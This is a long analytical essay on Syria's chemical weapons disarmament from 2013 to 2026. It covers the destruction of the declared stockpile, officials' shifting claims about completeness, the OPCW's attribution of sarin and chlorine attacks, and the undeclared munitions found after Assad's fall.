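- **At sea:** The most dangerous chemicals, mustard and the main precursor for sarin, went through an Italian port to the *Cape Ray*, an American ship fitted with equipment for hydrolysis, which breaks chemicals down with water. Its crew finished on 18 August 2014, several weeks early. Plants in Germany and Finland treated the liquid waste.
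- **In Britain, Finland and the United States:** Commercial plants destroyed the other exported chemicals. The last were 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride in Texas, some of them so corroded that the work lasted until January 2016.
- **In Syria:** The government destroyed the isopropyl alcohol and the unfilled munitions, and inspectors verified it.

Destroying the production facilities took longer still. When the *Ark Futura* sailed, the OPCW's Executive Council had not yet decided how Syria should destroy twelve of them, which were aircraft hangars and underground structures. In July 2014 the Council set deadlines for starting the work, which for the underground sites involved filling and plugging, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship*. In September 2018 the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* confirmed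 that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The total in October 2013 was 26 (18 plants and eight mobile units), but Syria had since amended its declaration. Inspectors kept visiting the underground sites every year to check that nobody had reopened them.

The operation was an extraordinary feat of engineering and diplomacy, but its schedule put removing the chemicals ahead of checking the declaration. OPCW experts did not travel to Damascus to work through the gaps in the declaration until April 2014. By then Syria had shipped about half of its chemicals, and the Joint Mission still depended on the government to deliver the rest. The order was defensible, since known sarin precursors in a war zone were a more urgent danger than possible undeclared ones. However, it meant that the part of the job the world was watching ended before anyone had established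 whether the declaration was complete.

### "Declared"

The OPCW verified that the chemicals, munitions and production facilities Syria had declared no longer existed, but not that Syria had declared everything. *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks*, on the website al-bab, points out that people on social media later cited the OPCW's work as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons, although that work covered only the weapons Syria had declared.

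The OPCW usually kept to this limit in its formal statements. When the last cylinders were destroyed in January 2016, it announced the destruction of "all chemical weapons declared by the Syrian Arab Republic". It never found the declaration accurate and complete. Üzümcü's successor, Fernando Arias, told the Security Council in December 2020 that the declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete, according to UN News' *Given gaps, inconsistencies, Syria's declarations on chemical weapons programme not considered accurate* (2020). The OPCW still considered it incomplete in March 2025, after Assad had fallen, according to North Press Agency's *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Remains Incomplete, OPCW Report Says* (2025).

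On the day of the last shipment, international officials did not always limit their claims to the chemicals Syria had declared. Üzümcü (2014), in *OPCW announces final CW shipment out of Syria*, spoke of "the last of the remaining chemicals identified for removal" and said he hoped to conclude soon the clarification of parts of the declaration. But in the same speech he said that "an entire arsenal" of this kind had never before been removed from a country in civil war. The Joint Mission headlined its statement *All of Syria's Chemical Weapons Material Removed* (2014), although the first paragraph gave the figure of 100 per cent only for "declared" materials. When the mission closed that September, its website credited it with "the timely elimination of the Syrian chemical weapons programme".

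The figure of 100 per cent was a percentage of a total that Syria itself had supplied, so it left room for doubt about whether the whole stockpile had been destroyed.

### How American officials dropped the word

Kerry (2014) was careful at first. In a written statement of 23 June, *Removal of Declared Chemical Materials from Syria*, he announced that "100 percent of the declared chemicals are out of war-torn Syria", but added that Syria still had to answer questions about its declaration.

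Four weeks later, in July 2014, Kerry defended Obama's foreign policy on television, saying, "We struck a deal where we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out." PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated this "Mostly True". Its article, *Kerry* (Greenberg, 2014), relied on the OPCW's announcement and treated the discrepancies in Syria's declaration as a minor qualification. PolitiFact withdrew the rating in April 2017, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun. *Revisiting the Obama track record on Syria's chemical weapons* (Greenberg, 2017) explained that PolitiFact judges claims by what people know at the time, and that later events had proved Kerry wrong. But the rating was too generous even by that rule, because the evidence in July 2014 supported a claim only about the weapons Syria had declared, and Kerry had made a claim about all of its chemical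 weapons.

Obama was again precise in his written statement of 18 August, when the *Cape Ray* finished. In the White House's *Statement by the President on the Completion by the M/V Cape Ray* (2014), he referred to Syria's "declared" stockpile and said that "serious questions remain" about omissions and discrepancies. The press did not always keep the qualifier "declared". The International Business Times ran the headline *All Of Syria's Chemical Weapons Have Been Destroyed, White House Says*.

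Ten days later Robert Mikulak, the American ambassador to the OPCW, was blunter. He told the Executive Council in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Robert P. Mikulak* (2014) that the declaration had gaps and inconsistencies visible on its face, and that "the burden lies squarely on Syria" to convince other countries that it had declared everything. Yet that autumn Kerry dropped the word "declared" partway through a sentence. In a news video posted on Dailymotion, he is quoted as saying that the threat of force had got "100 percent of the declared chemical weapons out of Syria", and then praising "the virtue of getting 100 percent of the chemical weapons out".

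By 2016 American officials had stronger grounds for doubt. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in February that Syria had not declared its whole programme, according to a fact check by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In April the State Department reported that Syria was violating the Convention and might still have chemical weapons.

In January 2017, in his last days in office, Obama nevertheless told CBS that "Assad got rid of his chemical weapons". In the American Presidency Project's *Interview with Steve Kroft of CBS News "60 Minutes"* (2017), Kroft objects, "For a while", and Obama retreats to a different claim, that if "90 percent or 95 percent" of the stockpile was gone, that was a lot of weapons out of the hands of jihadists and the regime. The next day his national security adviser, Susan Rice, also made two different claims. In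 MPR News' *Obama adviser Susan Rice cites Syrian war as biggest disappointment* (2017), she first speaks of removing the weapons "that were known", then says that Syria had been made to "verifiably give up its chemical weapons stockpile".

Nobody had measured the share that Obama mentioned, because doing so required knowing how much Syria had hidden. If the 1,300 tonnes that Syria gave up were 95 per cent of its stock, it had kept about 70 tonnes. If they were 90 per cent, it had kept about 145 tonnes. The missing Iraqi bombs of the 1980s would have held roughly 150 kilograms each, so even 70 tonnes of finished agent would fill more than 400 bombs of that size. Tonnage is also a poor measure of danger here, because more than a fifth of the declared weight was probably an alcohol that Syria could easily buy again.

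After Khan Sheikhoun, former deputy secretary of state Antony Blinken said, "We always knew we had not gotten everything." The Washington Examiner's *Obama official* (2017) contrasts this with the administration's earlier boasts, and Kerry later made a similar admission. "Always knew" may be hindsight, since the American statements of 2014 expressed doubts about the declaration without asserting that Syria had kept weapons. But those doubts gave officials a reason to keep the word "declared", which they mostly dropped when defending the deal in public. American diplomats at the OPCW went on pressing Syria, so the looser language does not seem to have misled the people doing the technical work, but it gave everyone else a false picture of what had been established.

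### Was an incomplete deal worth having?

Derek Chollet, an assistant secretary of defense at the time, gave perhaps the best defence of the agreement. In an interview with Lund (2016), in *The Long View*, he called it "inelegant or an ugly win" that had nonetheless made everyone safer. He argued that strikes would have dealt with only a small fraction of the chemicals, and that Obama would have been blamed if some of the rest had then been used or got loose. Chollet also found it odd that Americans who had fought a war over nonexistent weapons in 2003 now attacked a president for removing real ones.

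The numbers support him. Applied to the declared stock, the Pentagon's estimate implies that bombing would have eliminated 325 to 390 tonnes and left more than 900 with a government that would have had strong reason to hide them better. The agreement removed all 1,300 declared tonnes without bombing.

Blinken argued that without the deal Syria would have been "awash in chemical weapons", which would have fallen to Islamic State and similar groups, according to The New Daily's *History likely to rate Syria deal as Barack Obama's biggest blunder* (2017). The timing also helps his case. In the summer of 2014, just as the last chemicals left, the jihadist group Islamic State seized large parts of Syria and Iraq, and by 2016 Assad held perhaps 40 to 50 per cent of his country. Nobody can know which depots the group would have captured, but UN and OPCW investigators found that it fired mustard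 shells in 2015, so it was willing to use such weapons when it had them.

Some critics, such as former defense secretary Leon Panetta, think Obama damaged American credibility by not carrying out his threat. This argument is about deterrence, and it would hold even if Syria had declared every shell. The agreement also had a political drawback, because the OPCW had to work with Assad's government and, while it did so, the United States had to stop demanding his removal, at least implicitly. The deal did not end chemical attacks either. In April 2014, before the last shipment had left, reports began of helicopters dropping chlorine, an industrial chemical that the OPCW had not treated as part of Syria's weapons programme.

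Michael McFaul, Obama's former ambassador to Russia, instead criticized the inspections. He thought the episode showed the danger of making deals with dictators without a "comprehensive, invasive and permanent inspection regime". Stronger inspections would have been better, but Syria and Russia would have had to accept them, and the inspectors already had the right to enter undeclared sites but too little information about them. Permanent inspectors might have learned more over the years, though they would have been working in a country at war whose government controlled their movements.

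So the defence of the deal is convincing for the known chemicals, whether or not Syria's list was complete. Obama could have made the same case in 2014 by saying that Syria had given up at least 1,300 tonnes, that it might well have more, and that the inspectors needed continued support to find out. That announcement would have been less impressive, but it would have told the public that Syria's disarmament was unfinished.

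## What showed, before Assad fell, that Syria had kept weapons back?

OPCW experts began questioning the Syrian government about its declaration in April 2014, two months before the last declared chemicals left the country. They kept asking for ten years and found many gaps. These showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not that Syria still had chemical weapons, since Iraq's accounts had also been full of gaps even though it had disarmed. The sarin attacks of spring 2017 were better evidence. There were three in twelve days, nearly three years after the government had supposedly given up everything it needed to make sarin.

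### Ten years of questions

The OPCW assigned a Declaration Assessment Team to check the list. The team held 28 rounds of talks with Syrian officials between April 2014 and September 2024. According to an OPCW progress report from September 2024, it interviewed people from the weapons programme, visited sites, took samples and studied the documents that Syria supplied. Whatever Syria could not explain became an outstanding issue.

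As a result, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding parts of the programme that it had left out. It seems to have behaved rather like Iraq, which tended to admit things only after somebody asked about them, although even an honest government would have had to correct some mistakes if it had a month to write 714 pages. By September 2024 the team had recorded 26 issues and resolved seven of them.

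In October 2024 the OPCW explained why the other 19 issues worried it. Syria said it had destroyed or used up large quantities of agents and munitions before it joined the Convention, but inspectors could not fully verify this. Syria might also have made large quantities of agent that it never declared.

Syria told the OPCW that it had turned 2,000 chemical aerial bombs into ordinary ones and used them before joining. In a report on later attacks, the OPCW (2020) noted that it could not verify this without documents or physical evidence. The claim could have been true, because Syria was fighting a civil war and needed ordinary bombs, and Iraq had converted chemical shells in much the same way. But Syria had declared only about 1,230 unfilled munitions in 2013, so it was asking inspectors to accept without proof that it had used up more munitions than it had shown them.

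Samples that the team took in September 2020 and April 2023 at two sites that Syria had declared contained traces of chemical warfare agents or of chemicals that point to them. The team found Syria's explanation insufficient. In July 2024 it opened two new issues because the results suggested that Syria might have developed and produced weapons on a full scale at these sites without declaring it.

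That September, ten years after the team had started work, Syria handed over original production logs from one of its former plants in connection with one of the new issues. Iraq, by contrast, had always said that it had no such records left.

Inspectors also had questions about Barzah, a government research centre in Damascus. A sample from November 2018 contained a chemical on the Convention's Schedule 2, a list of controlled substances with some civilian uses. Nearly five years later, the OPCW was still waiting for enough technical information from Syria to close the matter. In September 2022 inspectors noticed boxes containing large quantities of another chemical there, which had both civilian and military uses.

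The OPCW could not tell from any of this what weapons Syria still had. A trace shows that a chemical was once present, but seldom how much of it there was or what became of the rest, and Syria's programme was decades old. The OPCW could have found the same things in a country that had lied about its past and then disarmed, as Iraq had.

### Khan Sheikhoun

On the morning of 4 April 2017, sarin killed around 100 people in Khan Sheikhoun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which established whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them, investigated first. The OPCW (2017) concluded that a large number of people had been exposed to sarin or a similar substance. Al-Bab (2017) noted that this finding ruled out the theories that the attack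 was a hoax or that bombs had hit a fertiliser store.

That question went to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council had created in 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its *Seventh report* (2017) describes how investigators narrowed eight explanations down to two main ones, that an aircraft had dropped a sarin bomb or that somebody had set off a device on the ground.

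Syria argued that a device on the ground had made the crater. It said the crater was the wrong shape for a bomb, most of the bomb was missing, and somebody had planted the few metal pieces in the hole. The Mechanism sent photographs and videos of the crater to three specialist institutes and two independent experts. They found that something heavy had most likely hit the road at high speed. A ground device would have damaged the surroundings more, and no witness had seen anyone place one. But the experts could not completely rule out a ground device, and one witness remembered waking to explosions when no aircraft were overhead.

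The evidence about aircraft was less clear. On 6 and 13 April the Syrian government had said publicly that its air force bombed the town with conventional weapons at around midday. Later an air force representative told the Mechanism that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day. Yet two authentic videos, filmed between 6:42 and 6:52 a.m., showed plumes of smoke over the town and recorded the sound of an aircraft. None of the plumes came from the sarin crater, so the videos showed that an air attack was under way but not that it had included sarin.

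Syria also supplied logbooks from its Shayrat airbase. They recorded two missions at the relevant time, but against targets 8 and 18 kilometres from Khan Sheikhoun. One of the pilots told investigators he had come no closer to the town than 7 to 9 kilometres. A flight map from another source put an aircraft about 5 kilometres away. A weapons expert said a bomb released at such distances could still have hit the town, depending on the aircraft's speed, height and course. The Mechanism acknowledged that it had found nothing specific to confirm whether a jet from Shayrat had attacked Khan Sheikhoun.

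Laboratory work linked the sarin more closely to the government by showing that its makers had most likely used a precursor from Syria's original stock. The Mechanism cautioned that this finding did not establish who had released the sarin.

The investigators never visited the town, which was in a war zone, and by then somebody had filled the crater with concrete. They still said they were "confident" that the Syrian government was responsible. Each piece of evidence has a weakness, but the weaknesses differ. To reject the finding, you have to suppose that rebels obtained sarin made from the government's own precursor, set it off on the ground during an air attack, and produced what looked to several experts like the impact of a bomb. This is possible, but much less likely than the Mechanism's explanation.

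### Ltamenah

While OPCW investigators were asking about Khan Sheikhoun, they heard of earlier attacks on Ltamenah, a rebel-held town about 15 kilometres away. The OPCW later set up an Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), whose first report, in April 2020, covered these attacks. The team concluded that Syrian jets had dropped sarin bombs on the edge of the town on 24 March 2017, affecting at least 16 people, and again on 30 March, affecting at least 60. It also found that on 25 March a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the town's hospital, which was in a cave. A surgeon who was operating at the time died a few hours later.

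This time investigators had metal fragments from the two sarin attacks. Specialists compared them with drawings of Syrian chemical bombs and concluded that they very likely came from the M4000, a model only Syria made. Syria had said that by November 2013 it had destroyed all its M4000s or used them as ordinary bombs. The specialists decided that a bomb converted for ordinary use would have broken into smaller, sharper pieces than these. So Syria's unverified claim to have converted 2,000 bombs was probably false for at least two of them.

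The main fragment from the 24 March attack reached the OPCW almost eleven months later, so someone could have tampered with it. The OPCW describes how the team traced its history through interviews and through videos whose location a specialist institute had confirmed. The team set aside another fragment, partly because it could not fully confirm where that fragment had been. It also had chemists test the inside of metal parts from the 30 March bomb. Two of these parts were still closed and hard to open, and they contained chemicals associated with sarin that would have been very hard to add afterwards.

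Flight records were also consistent with a Syrian air force attack. Opponents of the government ran a network of spotters, who watched the airbases and listened to pilots' radio traffic to warn people of air raids. On 30 March they reported that a jet with the call sign "Quds 1" had left Shayrat and attacked the area at around six in the morning. Witnesses on the ground gave about the same time. Other sources reported that a jet of the same type, the Su-22, left the base at 5:36 and landed at 6:03. Only the Syrian air force flew the Su-22 in that area. The pilot whom the Mechanism questioned about Khan Sheikhoun had also used the call sign "Quds 1", though he may not have been the pilot on 30 March.

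The laboratory comparison was more thorough than the one for Khan Sheikhoun. Three laboratories analysed the OPCW's samples of the main sarin precursor from Syria's stockpile. The chemical markers they expected from that stock matched those in samples from both sarin attacks on Ltamenah and from Khan Sheikhoun. The IIT knew of no other government or group that had made sarin with this profile, so the match helped investigators identify chemicals that Syria had not given up.

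### Could somebody else have done it?

The IIT also examined several ways rebels could have faked the attacks. For example, they might have collected old contaminated bomb parts from a Syrian test range and scattered them in the craters. Armed groups had come close to one such range in 2016 and early 2017, but the team could not confirm that they ever took it. The team also learned that Syria had tested the M4000 there with mustard, not sarin. And the rebels would have had to store the parts safely for months and place them just as Syrian jets were flying over.

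Perhaps the best argument against the theory that the attack of 24 March was faked is that it got almost no publicity. Anyone faking an attack would have wanted to turn the world against Assad, but the OPCW came across this one by chance. The IIT did not think that a group capable of such a complicated deception would have failed to publicize it.

The IIT found nothing to support the more plausible idea that the government lost some of its sarin or precursor to rebels during the war. Syria itself had repeatedly insisted that its stockpile was always under its full control. It presumably said this to show it was a responsible government, but the claim made it hard to blame anyone else for sarin that matched its own.

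### What sarin proves and chlorine does not

If the IIT and the Mechanism were right about the three sarin attacks, Syria must have kept some bombs, and it either kept some of its old precursor in 2013 or made more later. Either way, it had undeclared chemical weapons in 2017. Iraq's missing growth media and mustard shells never supported a conclusion like that. Syria's list could still have been complete only if somebody stole the chemicals before Syria joined the Convention, and Syria denied any such theft.

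The attacks do not show how much Syria had kept. The investigators attributed each of the three to a single sarin bomb, and the government could have had three such bombs or several hundred. No one knew where any others might be. The IIT received information that Syria had stored sarin precursors near Homs in March 2017, and that former members of the unit that used to fill chemical weapons were at Shayrat late that month. It did not publish its sources, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable this information was. Inspectors did not confirm that weapons remained until they found some in May 2026.

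Chlorine attacks are weaker evidence of hidden stocks. Factories and waterworks worldwide use chlorine to purify water and make bleach, plastics and medicines, and no country has to give it up. Dropping it on people violates the Convention, but a government can do so with a cylinder from a water treatment plant, without having kept a secret store. Chlorine is also hard to trace. The IIT noted that no single chemical unmistakably shows that someone has used chlorine gas or where it came from, and its case about the hospital in Ltamenah depended more on witnesses, flight data and the cylinder.

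The difference is not absolute, because the Convention counts chlorine as a chemical weapon if somebody intends to use it as one, and also covers equipment built for that purpose. Marks on the hospital cylinder suggested that it once had a steel frame with wheels and fins, for rolling it out of a helicopter. Syria should have declared any such frames. But a workshop could build more within days, so finding and destroying them would have achieved much less than finding the sarin.

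### Thirteen findings of responsibility

The Joint Investigative Mechanism named a culprit for six attacks, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists in its yearbook. The IIT's five reports cover another seven. Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts six of these against Assad's forces and one against Islamic State. In the order in which the attacks took place, the findings are:

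| Date | Place | Agent | Responsible | Finding by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism, 2016 |
| 16 March 2015 | Qmenas | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism, 2016 |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin | Chlorine | Syrian government | Mechanism, 2016 |
| 21 August 2015 | Marea | Mustard | Islamic State | Mechanism, 2016 |
| 1 September 2015 | Marea | Mustard | Islamic State | IIT, 2024 |
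| 15–16 September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Mustard | Islamic State | Mechanism, 2017 |
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT, 2026 |
| 24 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Syrian government | IIT, 2020 |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT, 2020 |
| 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | Syrian government | IIT, 2020 |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Sheikhoun | Sarin | Syrian government | Mechanism, 2017 |
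| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT, 2021 |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Syrian government | IIT, 2023 |

Seven of the ten attacks attributed to the government involved chlorine, so the direct evidence of retained sarin comes from only three attacks, all within two weeks. The table includes only some of the chemical attacks. By June 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission had found that 39 incidents involved or probably involved chemical weapons, and the IIT chose to investigate a few that were severe and well documented.

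The IIT's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe something, which international fact-finding bodies normally use and which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The team is not a court and cannot formally rule that a state has broken the Convention. Because Syria kept the team out of the country, its investigation was not going to produce the complete proof that Lavrov had demanded in 2013.

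### The objections

Syria denied every attack. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* quotes the Syrian foreign ministry calling the finding on Saraqib "fabricated". Syria also argued that rebels had a motive to stage attacks, because attacks turned foreign governments against Assad. Rebels did have that motive, and the IIT accepted that staging was possible. It asked Syria for evidence of staging, got none, and decided not to count that silence against Syria in its conclusions.

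Russia argued that Western countries had pushed through the creation of the IIT in violation of the Convention. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, repeated this at the UN Security Council's *9930th meeting* (2025), six months after Assad's fall. A letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) contains the same complaint, along with claims that the Convention works by consensus and that the team's conclusions about Ltamenah were "entirely predictable".

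The member states created the team by a vote in June 2018, using their power under the Convention to review members' compliance. Russia can dispute that reading of the treaty, but that doesn't affect whether a fragment came from an M4000. The charge that the results were predictable is more serious, since an investigation that can reach only one answer is worthless. The team's three findings against Islamic State weaken that charge somewhat, but every government on the Security Council was an enemy of Islamic State, so blaming it took no political courage. A finding against a Western-backed rebel group would have been better evidence of the investigators' independence, and they made none.

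After the change of government, Syria let the IIT in for the first time, which gave the investigators another chance to check their work. The OPCW (2026) says in its report on Kafr Zeita that the team still could not find any concrete information to support the old government's positions. Syria's new rulers had fought Assad and had no reason to look for evidence in his favour, but the team had full access to the country, and if rebels had staged the attacks, somebody might have said so by then.

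### The dispute over Douma

The most bitter argument was about the deaths in Douma, a town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The IIT concluded that at least one government helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people it could name, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Two former OPCW inspectors who had worked on the case disputed the Fact-Finding Mission's earlier report and said the OPCW had rewritten their draft and ignored their doubts. One thought it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand. Nebenzia told the Security Council that the report was a "direct forgery" and that the OPCW had persecuted the inspectors for seeking the truth.

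The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied in 2020 that the evidence did not support the two men's views and that much of the investigation had taken place after they had left it. Editing a draft is also not forgery, because investigators often change their minds as results come in. But this does not settle whether the OPCW handled the inspectors' objections properly, and answering their technical points more fully in public at the time would have helped its reputation. The IIT gave a more substantial reply after a two-year investigation of its own, which reached the same conclusion about chlorine as the earlier one.

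The cylinders might have helped resolve the argument, but they are gone. Syria had custody of the cylinders, which OPCW inspectors examined in November 2020. In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack on a former weapons plant had destroyed them. The plant was 60 kilometres from where the inspectors had last seen them, and Syria had moved them without permission. The OPCW asked for an explanation and was still waiting for one in October 2024.

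Even if Russia were right about Douma, the case that Syria kept sarin would hardly change, because Douma was a chlorine attack and the sarin evidence came from other places and samples, and mostly from other investigators. The sarin findings also did not depend on the OPCW alone. The Mechanism, a joint body that answered to the Security Council, had traced the sarin from Khan Sheikhoun to Syria's stock before the IIT existed. This weakens Nebenzia's wider argument that nobody could trust the OPCW about anything if it behaved this way over Douma.

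### Why Syria never had to correct its list

The Security Council never agreed on the measures threatened in Resolution 2118. In February 2017, after the Mechanism had blamed Syria for three chlorine attacks, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution to impose sanctions. That autumn Russia vetoed several attempts to extend the Mechanism's mandate, the first on 24 October, two days before the Mechanism delivered its finding on Khan Sheikhoun. The Mechanism closed in November.

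The United States fired missiles at Shayrat three days after the attack on Khan Sheikhoun, and it bombed Syria again with Britain and France after the attack on Douma. Such strikes could punish the government for using chemical weapons and perhaps deter it from using them again, but they could not make it reveal where the remaining weapons were.

No country has a veto in the OPCW, so governments that wanted to keep investigating moved the work there. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* describes how the IIT took over from the Mechanism. Syria refused to recognise the team or let it into the country, although Resolution 2118 obliged Syria to give the OPCW access to any site or person. The IIT had to investigate Ltamenah from abroad, with help from 16 member states.

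In July 2020, three months after the IIT's first report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every outstanding issue. Syria had done none of these by the deadline. In April 2021 the Conference of member states suspended several of Syria's rights, including its right to vote, until it met all three demands.

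Syria could hardly meet the first demand without confessing to attacks that it had spent three years denying. Iraq's leaders had been afraid to admit to old weapons programmes, and Assad's government would have been admitting to gassing its own people. A government that had nothing to do with Ltamenah could not have met the demand either, because it would have had no such sites to declare. The Executive Council had a stronger case than Powell had when he demanded that Iraq hand over its mobile laboratories, because it had bomb fragments and a chemical match. But the only penalty Syria faced for refusing was the loss of its vote in The Hague.

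The Declaration Assessment Team held its twenty-fourth round of talks in Damascus in February 2021. From April, the month of the suspension, Syria blocked the next round by refusing a visa to one of the team's experts and setting other conditions. The timing suggests retaliation, although the OPCW does not say so. The full talks stopped for more than two and a half years, but OPCW staff still made more limited visits and took the April 2023 samples during one of them.

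On 4 October 2023 Syria was still insisting on its conditions for new talks. The next day the OPCW sent it the results from those samples, which showed unexpected chemicals, and asked for an explanation by 20 October. On 9 October Syria agreed to new talks without any conditions. It may have decided after seeing the results that it would do better to take part, though an earlier meeting in Beirut may also have helped bring this about. Four more rounds followed within a year. In late October 2024 the team was still analysing the documents from the last round, and six weeks later Assad fled the country.

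## What has been found since December 2024, and can a willing government finish the list?

Assad's fall in December 2024 left Syria with a government that wanted the OPCW to find whatever he had hidden. In February 2025 Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, went to Damascus to meet the new leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa. Al-bab reported that the talks raised hopes that the full extent of Assad's chemical weapons activity would finally come out. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March.

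Unlike Assad's government, the new one did not restrict what inspectors could see. But al-Sharaa's side had fought against the army that ran the programme, so it often knew no more than the inspectors about where the weapons were.

### More than a hundred places to look

Syria's declaration, as amended, covered 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. In a progress report dated 24 May 2026, the OPCW wrote that more than 100 others may have been involved. By then, its teams had visited more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts several times.

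Those visits took about fourteen months, so at the same pace inspectors would need until roughly 2031 to see the rest. But a regional war had interrupted the visits, and they may now speed up. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, mentions a recent agreement between the OPCW and several Syrian ministers to work faster.

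Besides correcting Assad's list, the OPCW is carrying out what it described in March 2026 as a "comprehensive reassessment" of the whole programme, including a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions (OPCW, 2026).

Inspectors found decaying barrels buried at one site. Samples from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products, and samples from January 2026 contained a second agent. The OPCW named neither agent and gave no quantities, so the barrels may have held production waste or part of a hidden stock.

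By May 2026 the OPCW thought that at least four of the places it had visited could be sites Syria should have declared. If the same share held for the remaining 80 or so, there would be about 16 more. That may be too high, because the inspectors presumably started with the most promising places. But their list cannot include a store that nobody has told them about.

The new government has also handed over many documents. The OPCW received 34 sealed boxes in January 2026 and three more, holding over 7,500 pages, in March. By June, Syria put the total at more than 60,000 pages, according to the United Nations' summary of that month's Security Council meeting, *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

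If Syria's papers include the kind of production and filling records that Iraq said it lacked, inspectors could use them to draw up a material balance. Internal records would also be more believable than what Assad's officials wrote for the OPCW, because the people who wrote them did not expect inspectors to read them. But someone has to translate and analyse all the papers first.

### The discoveries of May 2026

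The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 17 March the OPCW pulled its staff out of Syria. In early May a team returned to search several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Security Council in June that the rockets were of the type that had hit Ghouta in 2013.

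Syria then amended its declaration in June, following the procedure that Iraq had evaded in 1991. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) quotes Nakamitsu's list of the additions: a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage sites for the finds.

In July the OPCW's Executive Council approved inspection arrangements for the storage sites at Al-Qutayfa and Homs and a plan for verifying the destruction. In August inspectors checked the stocks against the amended declaration and found that they matched. They also verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014.

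The match is weaker evidence of a complete declaration than it would normally be. Inspectors usually test a declaration that the state has already made, but here they searched alongside the Syrian authorities, and Syria then declared what they found. A list drawn up this way should be accurate, but it will leave out anything the search missed.

The search was still producing results in early November, when an OPCW team identified what it believed to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons. On 23 November Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies, told the OPCW's member states that Syria had destroyed a first chemical "missile" under OPCW verification. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), another report by the state news agency, calls this a turning point. It is unclear what al-Saleh meant by "missile". Ibrahim's account of a speech the next day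 by Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor, mentions only the 42 bombs. The missile may have been one of those, or one of the rockets found in May.

### What an empty bomb can prove

At the Security Council's September meeting, the American delegate said that the munitions awaiting destruction were empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets. The delegate compared the bombs with those dropped on Khan Sheikhoun and the rockets with those fired at Ghouta, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

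The bombs contradict the Assad government's statement that it had no M4000s left by November 2013. Until 2026 the main physical evidence against that statement was a few fragments from Ltamenah. Whole bombs are much stronger evidence, and they show that Assad's government kept some means of delivering nerve agent after it supposedly disarmed.

The empty bombs do not show how much agent Syria kept. An empty casing may be a leftover that nobody intended to fill again. But finding the bombs empty is not very reassuring, because Syria stored the ingredients of sarin separately and mixed them before use, so it had little reason to keep sarin bombs filled.

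The chemical Syria declared in June is a better clue to what Assad's government could still have made, but Nakamitsu did not tell the Council how much there was.

The finds also account for only a small part of what was missing. Even if all 42 destroyed bombs came from the 2,000 that Assad's government said it had converted and used up, they make up about 2 per cent of the 2,000. The rest may all have exploded in ordinary air raids, as the government said, or some may still be in a bunker.

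In September 2026, the declaration still had 19 outstanding issues, as many as when Assad fell. That is partly because one discovery rarely settles a whole issue. Finding some bombs, for example, does not establish how many there once were.

France's delegate warned in June, according to the United Nations, that the discovery had only started to show how much Assad's government had hidden. France is probably right that more remains, because inspectors have yet to visit most of the suspected locations and found these weapons soon after they started on the high-priority ones. The finds alone don't show this, since they would look the same if inspectors had found the last hidden store. Nobody can say whether what remains is a few crates of parts or a working stockpile.

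### Russia's reservations

Russia was more sceptical of the discoveries. In March, before the May finds, its delegate had complained that the OPCW was looking for things "supposedly concealed by the former Government", according to the United Nations' summary of that meeting, *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme*. In June Russia told the OPCW's supporters to "cool their ardour". By September it was arguing that the OPCW had blamed Assad's government for the finds without clear evidence. It pointed out that armed groups had controlled much of Syria during the war and that Islamic State had known how to make and use chemical weapons.

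The people who now guard the sites fought Assad and would like to see his officials convicted, so it is reasonable to ask who had custody of the weapons. Investigators should establish how each weapon got to where they found it, and the documents may help.

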